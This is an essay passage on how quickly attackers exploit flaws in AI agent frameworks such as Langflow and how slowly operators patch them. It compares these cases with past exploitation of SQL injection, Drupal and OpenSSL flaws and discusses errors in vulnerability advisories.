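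SQL injection became public in December 1998, and large automated attacks followed in 2008. Attackers used search engines to find pages that built database queries from visitors' input, then inserted links to malicious scripts into the sites' databases, which visitors' browsers then loaded. The attacks altered hundreds of thousands of pages. They worked because the sites' own code did not check its input. Microsoft warned website owners in June 2008 that the attacks exploited no particular flaw in its products.

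Those ten years cannot be compared directly with Langflow's 20 hours. The ten years run from the description of a technique to its use on a huge scale, while the 20 hours run from an advisory about one product to the first attack on it. Individual attackers used SQL injection long before 2008, as rain forest puppy's account of the forum break-in shows.

A fairer comparison is with a flaw in a single web product. In October 2014, the developers of Drupal, a system for running websites, disclosed an SQL injection flaw, and automated attacks began within hours. Drupal's security team later told owners to assume that attackers had compromised any site not updated within seven hours of the announcement. Attacks within a day of disclosure therefore happened years before agent frameworks existed.

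Exploitation soon after disclosure has also become more common across all software. Sysdig cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks more than 83,000 CVE entries and reports that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. This probably overstates the change, because attackers have had years to exploit flaws disclosed in 2018 for the first time, and late first attacks raise that year's median. The data does not yet include flaws from 2024 that attackers will first exploit in, say, 2027. The fall is still large enough to make the downward trend credible.

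PHP's emergency in October 2026 supports the same conclusion. According to The Next Web (2026), PHP released urgent fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found in AI-assisted audits. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attacks had succeeded on a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass exploitation.

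The pressure to patch within hours is therefore more a feature of the current period than of agent tooling. Attackers do not always exploit flaws in agent frameworks that quickly. The Hacker News (2026) describes another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-5027, which let attackers write files anywhere on the server. The security firm Tenable published it in late March, and the first reports of exploitation came in June. Security companies are more likely to write about the fastest cases, and Sysdig sells tools that detect attacks on unpatched systems.

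### Who installs the fix

In 2008, Microsoft could not release a patch for the websites under attack. The flaws were in code that each site's programmers had written, so each site needed its own repair. The maintainers of an agent framework can fix a flaw in it with a single patch that every operator installs. This is an advantage over the early web's hand-written pages, provided that maintainers respond and operators notice the patch.

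Maintainers' responses vary widely. Microsoft fixed Semantic Kernel's search filter before the flaw became public, whereas MS-Agent's flaw became public without a patch. Tenable contacted Langflow's maintainers three times in January and February about CVE-2026-5027 before making it public. Langflow 1.9.0, which The Stack names as the fixed version, came out in April, about three months after the first report, although The Stack says the fix took six months.

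Even operators who acted immediately on CVE-2026-33017 could remain unprotected. Langflow's release notes and the US National Vulnerability Database listed version 1.8.2 as fixed. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, could not find the fix among the changes, so they tested the release and took control of it with a published exploit. The maintainers quickly corrected the advisory, but the only fixed version available that day was a nightly build, an automatic daily release not normally used in production. The stable release came 27 days after the advisory and five days after CISA's deadline.

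The error also persisted after the correction. In GCVE's copy of the National Vulnerability Database record, the description lists versions before 1.9.0 as vulnerable, but the machine-readable field, last changed in June 2026, still ends the vulnerable range before 1.8.2. A scanner that relies on that field would report 1.8.2 as safe. Langflow's announcement of version 1.9 lists new features but does not mention the flaw, so an operator who read only the announcement would see no reason to upgrade quickly.

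The provider of a hosted service installs fixes itself. With a library such as LangChain, the application's developer must change the version, test the result and release the application again. With a self-hosted server such as Langflow, whoever set it up must install the fix. Sherlock describes teams that put such servers on public addresses to show a prototype to a colleague, after which nobody was responsible for updating them. This is one consultant's impression, but it resembles the situation in 1996, when site owners ran phf without knowing it.

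The best measurement of patching concerns the 2025 flaw in Langflow. Four weeks after its disclosure, Censys found 1,156 Langflow servers open to the internet. It identified 360 running a vulnerable version and 287 running a patched one, but could not determine the version of the other 509. The vulnerable share was therefore between 31% and 75%. It was 56% among servers with a known version, but these servers left access to their API unrestricted, so their owners may have been less careful than the rest.

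Eric Rescorla's *Security Holes... Who Cares?* (2003) is a rough counterpart for web servers. It followed a group of servers after researchers disclosed serious flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in July 2002. More than two thirds were still vulnerable after two weeks. The two studies used different samples and waited different lengths of time, so they cannot show whether patching has become faster or slower. Both found many servers still unpatched at a point when attackers in 2026 would have had weeks to reach them. There are no comparable figures for frameworks inside private applications, which Censys cannot see from outside.

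Operators also have to patch repeatedly. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a flaw CISA listed in August affected Langflow versions up to 1.10.0, so operators who had upgraded only to 1.9 were exposed again. ThaiCERT had reported another exploited Langflow flaw in July, and The Stack had counted three by June, bringing the total for 2026 to at least five.

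An operator relying only on patches would have had no finished release to install for nearly four weeks in March and April. Sysdig's other recommendation, to put Langflow behind a firewall or a separate login, could have kept out the outsiders who attacked in the first 20 hours, before anyone knew which version was safe.
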